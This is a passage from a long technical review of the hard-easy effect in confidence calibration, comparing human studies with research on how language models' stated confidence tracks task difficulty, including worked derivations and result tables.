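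The central value is harder to estimate than the slope. It is the point where the fitted line crosses the line of perfect calibration, and when $k$ is close to 1 the two lines are almost parallel, so a small error in the data moves the crossing a long way. The central value can also differ from what people expected beforehand. Before they saw a quiz, Moore and Healy's participants expected to get 5.36 questions right, but a line through the easy and hard results crosses at about 7.1. Moore and Healy suggest that people could judge their performance better on the easy quizzes, which would reduce the shrinkage there and move the crossing up.

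### Noise, scale ends and sorting

Some psychologists argue that the hard-easy effect comes from how researchers collect and sort the data. Moore and Healy write that Erev, Wallsten and Budescu pointed out in 1994 that random error pulls people's estimates towards the middle, so people who do very well underestimate their results.

Random error alone doesn't make mean confidence fall less than accuracy across datasets. Suppose someone's private estimate is always exactly right, but the number they report is 20 points too high or 20 points too low, equally often. Over many questions the errors cancel, so each dataset's mean confidence equals its accuracy, and the slope of confidence against accuracy is still 1.

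The ends of the scale prevent these errors from cancelling out. Suppose reports on a scale from 50 to 100 are equally likely to be 20 points too high or too low, except where the scale cuts them off. A person with a 95 percent chance of being right then reports either 75 or 100, which averages 87.5. With a 55 percent chance, the reports are 75 or 50, which averages 62.5. The true chances differ by 40 points and the average reports by 25, so the slope is 0.63 even though the private estimates are perfect. When a person is purely guessing, the true chance is 50 percent and no report can be lower, so any error adds overconfidence.

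Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that psychologists had paid too little attention to these scale-end effects and to two other problems they call linear dependency and regression effects. Linear dependency arises because researchers compare overconfidence with accuracy, when overconfidence is itself calculated as confidence minus accuracy. If a group is unlucky on one test, its measured accuracy drops and the test looks harder. Its measured overconfidence rises by as many points as its accuracy fell, although nobody's judgment has changed.

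This problem is most severe when researchers sort single questions by whether the model answered correctly. A perfectly calibrated model that states 90 percent confidence on half of its questions and 60 percent on the other half would average 78 percent on the questions it gets right and 66 percent on those it gets wrong. If a researcher labelled the correctly answered questions easy and the rest hard, accuracy would fall by 100 points from easy to hard and confidence by 12. The slope would seem to be 0.12, although the model's confidence falls one point for every point its true chance of being right falls.

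Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's first analysis was open to this objection because they sorted people and questions by results from the same data. They found that the most knowledgeable people were clearly underconfident on the easiest questions, and the least knowledgeable were very overconfident on the hardest. They then made a hard test and an easy test, each with 50 questions from an earlier experiment, and gave the hard test to 48 new people and the easy test to 45 others. Lichtenstein and colleagues report essentially the same calibration as before. Lucky or unlucky answers in the first group could not have affected the second, so sorting does not explain the effect here. The scale still ended at 50 and 100, so this test does not rule out the other half of the objection.

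For language models, the size of the sorting problem can be calculated. Random error in measured accuracy reduces the slope by a factor of

$$1 - \frac{\text{variance of the sampling error}}{\text{variance of measured accuracy across datasets}} .$$

Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on the nine sets of science questions has a standard deviation of about 21 points. Even with a standard error of 5 points on every set, sampling error would only lower a slope of 1 between accuracy and stated confidence to about 0.94. It could not produce the slopes of about 0.1 that this model showed.

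The choice of questions can also create overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which most people confidently get wrong. Good calibration is impossible on a test with many such questions. Moore and Healy describe a similar argument by Gigerenzer and colleagues, who hold that overestimation largely disappears when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar subject. The filter that Humanity's Last Exam applied to its questions raises the same concern for models.

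Harvey (1997) disputed the random-error explanation, arguing that its supporters seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain, and concluded that no single theory accounted for all the findings. The cause also matters less to someone who sees only the reported number, because a slope of 0.6 understates the difference between an easy task and a hard one by the same amount whether noise or poor judgment produced it.

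### Why an agent unsure of the difficulty should shrink its estimates

Moore and Healy accept that people's estimates shrink towards a central value, but argue that this is a reasonable response to imperfect information.

They argue that after a quiz, a person's best estimate of the score lies between what they expected beforehand and their gut feeling about how it went. That feeling is right on average but imprecise, so an unusually good feeling may mean that the quiz went well, or it may partly be a mistake.

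If both the expected scores and the errors follow normal distributions, Bayes's rule gives the weight exactly. Let $V$ be the variance of the scores that the person expects across quizzes, and $E$ the variance of the error in the gut feeling. The best estimate is the shrinkage equation with the prior expectation as $m$, the gut feeling in place of $p$, and

$$k = \frac{V}{V+E}.$$

Because the feeling is right on average, the average estimate on quizzes with true score $p$ is $m + k(p-m)$. If a person knows the score exactly, $E = 0$ and their estimate doesn't shrink toward $m$ at all, but if their feeling carries no information about the score, they should ignore it and always state $m$.

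Suppose an agent expects tasks with an average success rate of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 20 points, and its sense of its own performance has an error of 15 points. Its $k$ is 400/625, or 0.64. It states 79 percent on average for tasks where its true chance is 90 percent, and 41 percent for tasks where its true chance is 30 percent, which is a clear hard-easy effect. But across all the tasks for which the agent states 79 percent, its true chance averages 79 percent. The agent is perfectly calibrated over the tasks it expected to meet, and the effect appears only when we sort those tasks by true difficulty. A hard-easy effect therefore does not by itself prove poor judgment.

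The experiment gives this account some support. Participants' estimates of their own scores depended mostly on the actual score (a weight of 0.86) and slightly on what they had expected beforehand (0.08). As the theory predicts, participants who were less sure of their score, and so considered a wider range of scores likely, underestimated more on easy quizzes and overestimated more on hard ones (correlations of 0.45 and 0.47). Moore and Healy's predictions require only that estimates fall somewhere between the expectation and the evidence, and they don't claim that people follow Bayes's rule perfectly.

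If a language model cannot tell hard questions from easy ones, the same defence could justify confidence that falls only slightly on harder questions, but not confidence that is high overall. Such a model should state its average accuracy over the questions it expects to meet. Stating about 85 percent on tests where it gets a third of the answers right is defensible only if such tests are rare. The defence also assumes that the agent does not know how hard the task is, so a test that states the difficulty is especially useful.

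### One LifeEval question, step by step

Michael and colleagues preregistered their LifeEval study, meaning they published their plans before collecting the data. They tested five models sold as reasoning models and six sold as chat models. All 11 gave usable answers to 751 of the test's 808 questions.

In one sample question, the model estimates the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, then states how likely the estimate is to be within 5 years of the truth. In the sample response, the model guesses 78 and states a confidence of 0.35 that the man will die between the ages of 73 and 83.

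The researchers find the true probability from life tables, which the United States Social Security Administration publishes. For each age $i$ the table gives $q_i$, the probability that a man who has reached that age dies before the next birthday. Multiplying the yearly survival chances gives $S_i$, the share of 25-year-olds who reach age $i$:

$$S_i = \prod_{j=25}^{i-1} (1-q_j), \qquad p = \sum_{i=73}^{83} S_i\, q_i .$$

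Each term $S_i q_i$ is the share of men who die at age $i$, which equals the share who reach $i$ minus the share who reach $i+1$. The sum therefore simplifies to $S_{73} - S_{84}$. If, for example, 68 percent of these men reached 73 and 40 percent reached 84, the true probability would be 28 percent, and the model's 35 percent would be 7 points too high.

The researchers set the difficulty by repeating this calculation for every possible guess and taking the highest result. A margin of 1 year covers only three ages at death, so even the best guess usually has a low chance of being right. A margin of 20 years covers 41 ages. A higher minimum age also makes the question easier, because it leaves fewer possible ages at death.

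This design removes the sorting problem. The researchers set the difficulty before any model answers, and they take the model's score from a table of probabilities, so the chance timing of a death cannot affect it. They had preregistered a different scoring rule, which would have marked each guess only as inside or outside the true range. The new rule is a better measure of a probability, but this part of the analysis was not preregistered.

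### The pooled results

The paper gives averages over all the models for the smallest and largest margins (in percent).

| Margin | Mean stated confidence | True probability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2 | 9.6 | 24.6 |
| 20 years | 80.5 | 92.0 | −11.5 |

Both halves of the hard-easy effect are present. The slope between the two rows is

$$k = \frac{80.5 - 34.2}{92.0 - 9.6} = \frac{46.3}{82.4} \approx 0.56,$$

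and the shrinkage equation then gives $m \approx 66$. On these questions, the models as a group were overconfident when their true chance was below about 66 percent and underconfident when it was above.

A straight line fits any two points, so the slope of 0.56 should be checked against other figures. Averaged over the 11 models and all margins, the true probability was about 53 percent and stated confidence was about 61 percent, close to the 59 percent the line predicts. Overconfidence rises with difficulty at an average rate of 0.48 across the models, which implies a slope of about 0.52. The models range from almost no change in confidence to a fall almost as large as the fall in accuracy, so 0.56 describes the group and not a typical model.

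Noise at the ends of the scale cannot easily explain the result for the 1-year margin. Errors of equal size in both directions would raise an average from 9.6 to 34.2 only if the reports alternated between 0 and about 68. The models often rounded to multiples of 5, but that moves a number by at most 2.5 points. At the 20-year margin, the models fell only 11.5 points short, and noise could explain more of the gap.

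Moore and Healy's defence doesn't fit the 1-year margin well either. A stated confidence of 34 percent implies that over a third of the people described die within a particular three-year span, which is more than three times the true share. The prompt includes the margin, so the model has little reason to doubt that the question is hard. It could still be unsure how widely ages at death vary, but basic knowledge of human lifespans should rule out a share that high for a young adult.

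Across all six question sets, the models stated 88 percent confidence and got 79 percent of answers correct. This 9-point overconfidence depends on the mix of questions, as the shrinkage model predicts, and the models were underconfident on the science and reading tests. The LifeEval line does not fit the whole collection. At 79 percent accuracy it predicts 73 percent confidence, which is 15 points below what the models stated. The central value therefore changes with the type of task, and a line fitted to one kind of question cannot correct the confidence a model states on another.

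### Whether the models had memorised the life tables

Life tables are public, so models have probably seen them in training and could recall the right probability instead of judging their own chances. Michael and colleagues therefore searched the written reasoning in all 8,261 responses for terms that suggested knowledge of the tables. The search flagged 6,244 responses, many only for general remarks about life expectancy. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge how strongly each response pointed to specific values from the tables.

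| Verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 4,188 | 50.7% |
| Weak evidence | 2,225 | 26.9% |
| Strong evidence | 1,846 | 22.3% |

The hard-easy effect remained when the analysis included only the responses with no evidence. Overconfidence rose with difficulty at an average rate of 0.49, compared with 0.48 in the full data.

The check is weaker for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Each had only 35 to 45 of the 751 responses left, and the paper warns that their results may largely reflect memory. The judge was also one of the models in the study, and it could see only what a model wrote, so it could miss a remembered figure that the model used without mentioning it.

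Memorised tables are unlikely to have caused the hard-easy effect, because a model that had memorised the right probabilities should state them more accurately at every margin. If memorisation distorted the pooled slope, it probably made the slope too steep, and the models' stated confidence would vary less with difficulty on similar questions with no published answers.

### What the margin in the prompt gives away

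The margin in each LifeEval prompt shows the model how hard the question is. Michael and colleagues present this as an advantage because models can detect the differences in difficulty. The result is strong evidence of shrinkage, since the models adjusted their confidence too little even though the prompt showed them the difficulty.

The LifeEval result is much weaker evidence about ordinary datasets. A chemistry question does not come with a label giving the model's chance of answering it correctly. The model has to detect a missing fact or a doubtful step in its reasoning, and it may miss both. We should therefore expect lower slopes on such questions than on LifeEval. GPT-4o's slope was about 0.40 on LifeEval and at most 0.24 on the science questions with the ordinary prompt, which fits this expectation. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different prompts.

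The source of the uncertainty also differs. Complete knowledge would be enough to answer every question correctly on a chemistry test, but not on LifeEval, because nobody can predict the year of a stranger's death. LifeEval therefore measures how well models estimate chance in the world, not how well they estimate gaps in their own knowledge. The paper describes the task as idiosyncratic and warns that the results may not generalise.

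### Whether models respond less than people do

Xu and colleagues reported a version of the hard-easy effect in AI in 2025, before Michael and colleagues called their own finding of it novel. Xu and colleagues found that models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. They also reported that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people, using human data from Moore and Healy's trivia quizzes.

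The fairest comparison uses the quiz prompt, because the students also estimated their scores after answering. The accuracy and ECE figures for high-school biology and expert chemistry put limits on each model's slope. The upper limits again rest on the assumption that the model was overconfident in every bin on the chemistry questions.

| Who estimated the score | Confidence slope |
|---|---|
| Moore and Healy's students | 0.88 |
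| GPT-4o | 0.37 to 0.54 |
| Llama-3-70B | at most 0.27 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | at most 0.24 |

All three models adjusted their confidence to task difficulty less than the students did, so the claim holds for this comparison. GPT-4o came closest to the students, and its slope was clearly higher than with the ordinary prompt.

The two groups took different tests, however. Xu and colleagues could not obtain the original questions, so they gave the models multiple-choice science questions, where a guess is right about a quarter of the time. The students also earned money for accurate estimates and learned their score after every quiz, while the models received neither payment nor feedback. The students' advantage may therefore come partly from the conditions of the experiment.

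The choice of human data matters even more. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, where people stated a probability for each answer, the slope was about 0.39. That task is closer to the ordinary prompt, which asks a model for its confidence in a single answer. With that prompt, slopes ranged from about 0.06 to 0.24 for the three main models, and Llama 3.2 90B reached 0.36 in physics. Most of these models' confidence still fell less than people's as questions got harder, but the gap is far smaller than in the comparison with the trivia quizzes.

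On LifeEval, the pooled slope of 0.56 is higher than the human figure of 0.39, but the models had the help of a visible margin. Michael and colleagues did not give LifeEval to people, so their study does not show whether people would have made better use of the same help.

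## The case that some models and some prompts do track difficulty

The pooled LifeEval slope of 0.56 averages over 11 models. Some stated almost the same confidence whatever the margin, while others lowered their confidence by nearly one point for each point their chance of success fell.

### LifeEval results for each model

Michael and colleagues regressed each model's overconfidence on difficulty. The coefficient, $b$, is the number of points of overconfidence that each extra point of difficulty adds. Difficulty is 1 minus the best achievable score, so if a model's own score $s$ moves one for one with the best achievable score, an extra point of difficulty lowers $s$ by one point. Stated confidence $c$ equals the score plus overconfidence, so it changes by $-1+b$, and

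$$\text{confidence slope} = \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta s} = \frac{-1+b}{-1} = 1-b .$$

The assumption that a model's score falls one point for each point of difficulty is only roughly right. Ten of the models scored within 4 points of the average ceiling of 56.8 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B fell 8 points short. If a model's score fell by only 0.9 points per point of difficulty, its slope would be $1 - b/0.9$. That would lower GPT-4o's slope from 0.40 to 0.33 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.95 to 0.94. These changes are small compared with the differences between models.

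The last two columns of the table use only the responses in which the judge model found no evidence of memorised life tables.

| Model | Coefficient | Slope | Slope, no sign of memory | Responses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.996 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 731 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 252 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 238 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.782 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 709 |
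| GPT-4o | 0.604 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 706 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.327 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 483 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.192 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 261 |
| o3 | 0.189 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.180 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 692 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.092 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.053 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 45 |

Every model got the same prompt, which showed the margin, and wrote brief reasoning before its guess. But Claude Haiku 3's confidence did not fall as the questions got harder, while DeepSeek-R1's fell almost as much as it should have. A claim about how language models respond to difficulty therefore depends heavily on which models the researcher picked.

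The five models sold as reasoning models did much better on average than the six chat models. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48 for the chat models. Correlation measures how consistently confidence moves in the right direction, not how far it moves. A model that moved its confidence by exactly half of every change in the true probability would have a correlation of 1 and a slope of 0.5.

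Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception among the chat models, with a slope of 0.81. Michael and colleagues count it as a chat model, but users can set how long it reasons before it answers. The other five chat models have an average slope of 0.16, compared with 0.83 for the reasoning models.

Memorisation may explain some of the best results. The judge found strong evidence of memorised tables in 71.5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's responses, 71.0 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50.1 percent of o3's. The two Claude Sonnet models are better evidence that models track difficulty, because the judge found such evidence of memorisation in fewer than 1 percent of their responses. Claude Sonnet 3.7's slope was still 0.82 across the 692 responses that showed no sign of memorisation.

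On ordinary questions, however, the same two Claude models lowered their stated confidence much less as their accuracy fell. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 97.3 percent of a set of science trivia right and 41.9 percent of the law school logic questions, but its mean stated confidence only fell from 92.5 to 80.9 percent, a slope of 0.21. Claude Sonnet 4's slope between the same two sets was 0.39. DeepSeek-R1 got over 95 percent of the logic questions right, so it needs a harder test. It got 8.5 percent of the text questions on Humanity's Last Exam right, and the bounds put its mean stated confidence there between about 45 and 82 percent. On the science trivia, it got 97.6 percent right and its confidence was 93.4 percent, so its slope between the two tests is between 0.13 and 0.55. That range is rough because the tests used different prompts, but even its upper end is far below 0.95.

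The near-perfect slopes come from models released in 2025 or earlier, on a task whose prompt includes the difficulty. The low confidence of newer models in ConfidenceBench is no better evidence, because the wording of those questions also reveals the difficulty.

### Reasoning before stating a confidence

LifeEval can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because its reasoning models are also newer or larger than most of its chat models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer by comparing six reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. Each model had to work out an answer, reason about how sure it was, and then choose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Some reasoning models usually skipped the second step, so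 the researchers forced them to do it.

The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. Two of the datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, consist of short factual questions that reasoning does little to help answer, so both kinds of model had similar accuracy. This makes the two datasets useful for comparing confidence. In the table, the figure after each slash is accuracy plus ECE, which is the upper bound on mean stated confidence. The last column is the slope between the two bounds.

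| Model | TriviaQA | NonambigQA | Slope between bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (ordinary) | 71.8 / 84.7 | 51.7 / 81.4 | 0.16 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7 / 76.9 | 49.1 / 68.6 | 0.35 |
| OR1-Preview (reasoning) | 73.8 / 79.0 | 47.0 / 68.9 | 0.38 |
| GLM-4 (ordinary) | 81.4 / 89.8 | 64.0 / 88.6 | 0.07 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4 / 85.3 | 57.0 / 77.9 | 0.29 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (ordinary) | 71.5 / 84.5 | 51.1 / 81.3 | 0.16 |
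| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7 / 79.1 | 45.2 / 74.0 | 0.22 |

The table omits two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, because the paper reports identical figures for both in every column, which is probably a mistake.

In each family the reasoning models have the steeper slope, but these numbers may overstate how steep it is. The slope between bounds equals the true slope only if a model was overconfident in every bin on both sets. R1-Distill-Qwen was almost perfectly calibrated on TriviaQA whenever it stated more than 60 percent, so its mean confidence there could be well below 76.9 percent. The lowest mean consistent with its ECE is 68.5 percent, which would make its slope about zero.

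The drop in overall confidence is much clearer. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's mean confidence was at most 68.6 percent, while Qwen2.5-Instruct's was probably near 81 percent at almost the same accuracy. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80 percent of its answers in the top two confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely, although it rarely went below 55 percent. A model that lowers its confidence on both easy and hard sets will have a smaller ECE wherever it used to be overconfident, even if its slope stays the same.

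Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call slow thinking, in which a model tries alternatives, checks its work and backtracks. They stopped the chain of thought at different points and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level each time. Reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as the chain went on, but ordinary models did not. When they removed the slow-thinking passages, calibration got significantly worse. Ordinary models became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of slow thinking, whereas telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little.

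Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how long the same R1-Distill-Qwen model reasoned. They gave it 270 factual and mathematical questions without answer options. To lengthen the reasoning, they added "Wait" each time the model tried to stop, then cut it off at a fixed length and collected its answer and confidence. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), accuracy rose from 41 to 63 percent and AUROC from 0.56 to 0.80. On the factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84 with about 200 tokens while accuracy barely changed, so better answers don't explain that gain.

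Even with an AUROC of 0.80, the model's stated confidence may differ little between easier and harder datasets. After reasoning, the model stated an average confidence of about 95 percent on right answers and about 80 percent on wrong ones. If those averages stayed the same across datasets, mean stated confidence would fall by only 0.15 points for each one-point drop in accuracy (a slope of 0.15). At 63 percent accuracy, it would be about 89 percent, or 26 points too high.

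Without reasoning, the model was probably no less confident on the mathematical questions than on the factual ones, although its accuracy was 27 percent on the former and 51 percent on the latter. AUROC was 0.66 on the factual questions, 0.59 on the mathematical ones and 0.56 on all the questions together. Lower confidence on mathematics would have raised the pooled figure, but it was below both of the others. With 200 tokens of reasoning, the model's accuracy on the two kinds was nearly equal, so we can't tell from this experiment whether reasoning would have corrected the problem.

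### When more reasoning raises confidence

Longer reasoning can also make confidence less well calibrated. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) used 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the reports' scientists had labelled with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers asked models to predict each label, scored the labels from 0 to 3, and compared the average prediction with the scientists' average.

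Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the climate statements 6 percent too high with no reasoning and 21.3 percent too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second set, about how sure experts are that various substances and exposures cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6 to 35.6 percent. A little reasoning raised the model's accuracy in predicting the climate labels from 41.7 to 45.0 percent, but accuracy was down to 35.7 percent at 768 tokens and back at 41.7 percent with the largest budget, over 24,000 tokens.

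In this experiment, the model judges how certain scientists are of a claim rather than stating confidence in its own answer. The results therefore don't contradict Yoon and colleagues, who measured confidence in the model's own answers, but they do rule out the idea that more reasoning always makes a model more cautious. In a familiar pattern, every model gave higher ratings to statements that the scientists rated higher, but the slopes ranged only from 0.05 to 0.36, and models overrated mainly the statements with low and medium labels.

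### Asking for the estimate without the answer

Xu and colleagues tried a method that takes less time and computing power than reasoning. They asked for the confidence estimate and the answers in separate prompts, which they call answer-free confidence estimation. For each group of ten questions, the model estimates how many it can answer, from 0 to 10, without explanation. An estimate of 7 counts as 70 percent confidence, and the average over all groups is the mean stated confidence for the dataset.

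GPT-4o's mean estimate was 75 percent on NQ-open, where it got 74 percent right, and 25 percent on SimpleQA, where it got 36 percent right. Its confidence fell by 50 points while its accuracy fell by 38, a slope of 1.32 points of confidence per point of accuracy. On the same two sets, the slope was −0.23 with the ordinary prompt and 0.00 with the quiz prompt.

The SimpleQA figures cannot all be correct, however. The paper reports an ECE of 6 points for this test, but mean stated confidence is 11 points below accuracy, and ECE can never be smaller than that gap. Accuracy may have been 31 percent, the figure the paper gives for the ordinary prompt, which would make the gap exactly 6 points. If only one of the three numbers is wrong, the slope is between 0.87 and 1.32. The result holds across that range, but it comes from one model and 100 questions per set.

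SimpleQA questions are also unusually easy to recognise as hard. Podolak and Verma quote one that asks for the year Augustus De Morgan published an article called "Trochoidal Curve" in the Penny Cyclopaedia. A model can predict that it will probably fail that question without attempting it.

The science questions are a better test, because a hard chemistry question can look much like an easier one. Between high-school biology and expert chemistry, GPT-4o's slope with the answer-free prompt was at least 0.61, based on the ECE bounds. Its slope was 0.14 to 0.24 with the ordinary prompt and 0.37 to 0.54 with the quiz prompt.

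Xu and colleagues describe the confidence of Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet as relatively flat regardless of accuracy, but their accuracy and ECE figures suggest a real effect, though a weaker one than for GPT-4o. The minimum slopes with the answer-free prompt are 0.40 for Llama-3-70B and 0.42 for Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with at most 0.27 for either model with the quiz prompt. The slope for Llama 3.2 90B did not improve, falling from 0.36 to 0.30. That model did become less overconfident, as its mean confidence fell from 92.4 to 80.0 percent on high-school physics and from 83.2 to 73.9 percent on expert physics.

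The method worsens calibration on easy questions. On college biology, ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points for Llama-3-70B and from 4.2 to 17.1 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues say it may cause underconfidence on easier tasks. If underconfidence also explains the higher ECE on high-school biology, the slopes of these two models are close to the minimums above.

In answer-free estimation, the model gives its estimate without having answered, and it judges ten questions together instead of one. The quiz prompt helps separate the effects of these two changes because it also covers ten questions but asks for the answers first. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's mean was 87 percent with the ordinary prompt, 78 with the quiz prompt and 25 with the answer-free prompt, so most of the drop came from leaving out the answers. On expert chemistry, the upper bound on its mean fell from 83.5 to 69.5 to 53.9 percent,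 which suggests that grouping the questions mattered about as much as leaving out the answers.

Xu and colleagues found no substantial difference when they used groups of five or shuffled the questions. Testing a single question with an estimate and no answer would settle the matter, but they did not do this.

This result is consistent with the benefits of reasoning, even though reasoning has the model do more work before it states a confidence and this method has it do less. Both worked better than having the model write a short answer and immediately rate it.

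### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Prompts can only use what a model has already learned to express, but researchers can also train the model on its stated confidence directly. Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so a lucky guess gets as much as a correct answer the model was sure of.

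Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misjudged confidence. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence as a fraction, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2 .$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. To see why, let $p$ be that chance. The expected reward is

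$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

The second term disappears when $q = p$, so honest confidence is always best. The remaining term, $p^2$, is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore can't gain by stating zero confidence in an answer it knows is wrong, since that earns nothing.

Some other proper scoring rules can reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than for a real attempt. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.19, even with honest confidence, while the deliberately wrong answer would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds for bounded scoring rules, but the logarithmic score is unbounded.

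Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and expert science.

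| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Six unseen sets: accuracy | Six unseen sets: ECE | Six unseen sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward stated 100 percent confidence on practically every answer, so the slope of its confidence against difficulty was about zero. This can be inferred from its scores, because its accuracy and ECE add up to 100 on HotpotQA and to 99.9 on the unseen sets, and its Brier score equals its error rate in both cases.

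Adding the Brier score to the training reward removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement partly carried over to unseen datasets, where the error was about half that of the untrained model but seven times as large as on HotpotQA.

Averages over six datasets cannot show whether the trained model lowers its confidence on harder unseen datasets. Suppose a model learned from HotpotQA to state 62 percent on everything, then got 35 percent right on half of the unseen datasets and 77 percent right on the other half. Its average accuracy would be 56 percent and its average ECE 21 points, almost exactly the figures in the table, even though its confidence never changed with difficulty. The trained model did better than this hypothetical one, since it also separated right answers from wrong ones and had a lower Brier score (0.21 against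 0.25). But that advantage could come from telling questions apart within each dataset. Only a comparison of mean stated confidence with accuracy on each unseen dataset would show how much the model responds to difficulty.

*ConfTuner* (2025) applies the same kind of score without reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes the probabilities a model gives to all the confidence levels it could write, rather than rewarding only the one it does write. The paper proves that this version of the Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, and reports that a model trained on one fixed set of confidence levels can express its confidence in other forms. It leaves open how far the method extends to more complex conversations, and notes that calibration in practice also depends on the training data, the model's architecture and the optimisation. A proper scoring rule rewards confidence that matches the chance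 of being correct on the training questions, but it cannot guarantee that the model will recognise kinds of difficulty missing from those questions.

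## Whether knowledge, mathematics and reasoning tasks give the same answer

Researchers who disagree about stated confidence have often used different questions. Xu and colleagues mainly used science exams, while Michael and colleagues got their clearest result from questions about life expectancy. Both groups could be right about their own tasks if, for example, confidence fell as questions got harder in mathematics but not in factual recall. The best test is to give the same model several types of task, ideally with an easy and a hard set of each.

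### Obscure facts, medicine and competition mathematics

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, tested twelve models on three question sets. SimpleQA has short questions about obscure facts. MedQA has four-option questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and they used the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. Each model gave its answer and its confidence in the same response.

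The table shows eight of the models. In each cell, accuracy plus ECE gives the upper bound on mean stated confidence. All values are percentages.

| Model | SimpleQA | MedQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6 + 49.0 = 66.6 | 91.8 + 3.3 = 95.1 | 65.0 + 24.2 = 89.2 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0 + 58.5 = 70.5 | 91.0 + 2.6 = 93.6 | 75.0 + 7.2 = 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9 + 52.7 = 82.6 | 92.1 + 2.6 = 94.7 | 66.7 + 17.6 = 84.3 |
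| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6 + 60.8 = 80.4 | 86.9 + 4.4 = 91.3 | 85.0 + 5.9 = 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4 + 70.5 = 91.9 | 91.3 + 3.5 = 94.8 | 11.7 + 73.8 = 85.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4 + 68.1 = 87.5 | 84.0 + 3.6 = 87.6 | 8.3 + 52.8 = 61.1 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9 + 82.6 = 93.5 | 80.0 + 11.4 = 91.4 | 5.0 + 62.5 = 67.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9 + 84.2 = 93.1 | 79.8 + 10.6 = 90.4 | 11.7 + 81.4 = 93.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the reliability of confidence depends strongly on the task. GPT-4o's expected calibration error ranges from 3.5 to 73.8, mostly because its accuracy differs between tasks. Its stated confidence varies much less, and the upper bound on its mean ranges only from 85.5 to 94.8.

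GPT-4o mini answered only 8.9 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, but its mean confidence was between 75.3 percent (expected calibration error minus accuracy) and 93.1 percent (expected calibration error plus accuracy).

Between MedQA and SimpleQA, DeepSeek-V3.2's confidence fell by at least 22 points and GPT-oss-120b's by at least 18. If the models were overconfident in every bin on SimpleQA, which is likely given their low accuracy, the slopes were 0.30 to 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.23 to 0.29 for GPT-oss-120b, 0.11 to 0.19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03 to 0.16 for Grok-3 Mini. None of the other eight models had a slope above 0.07. On the same assumption, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small and Mistral Large were more confident on SimpleQA's obscure facts than on MedQA's medical questions, although they got far fewer of the facts right.

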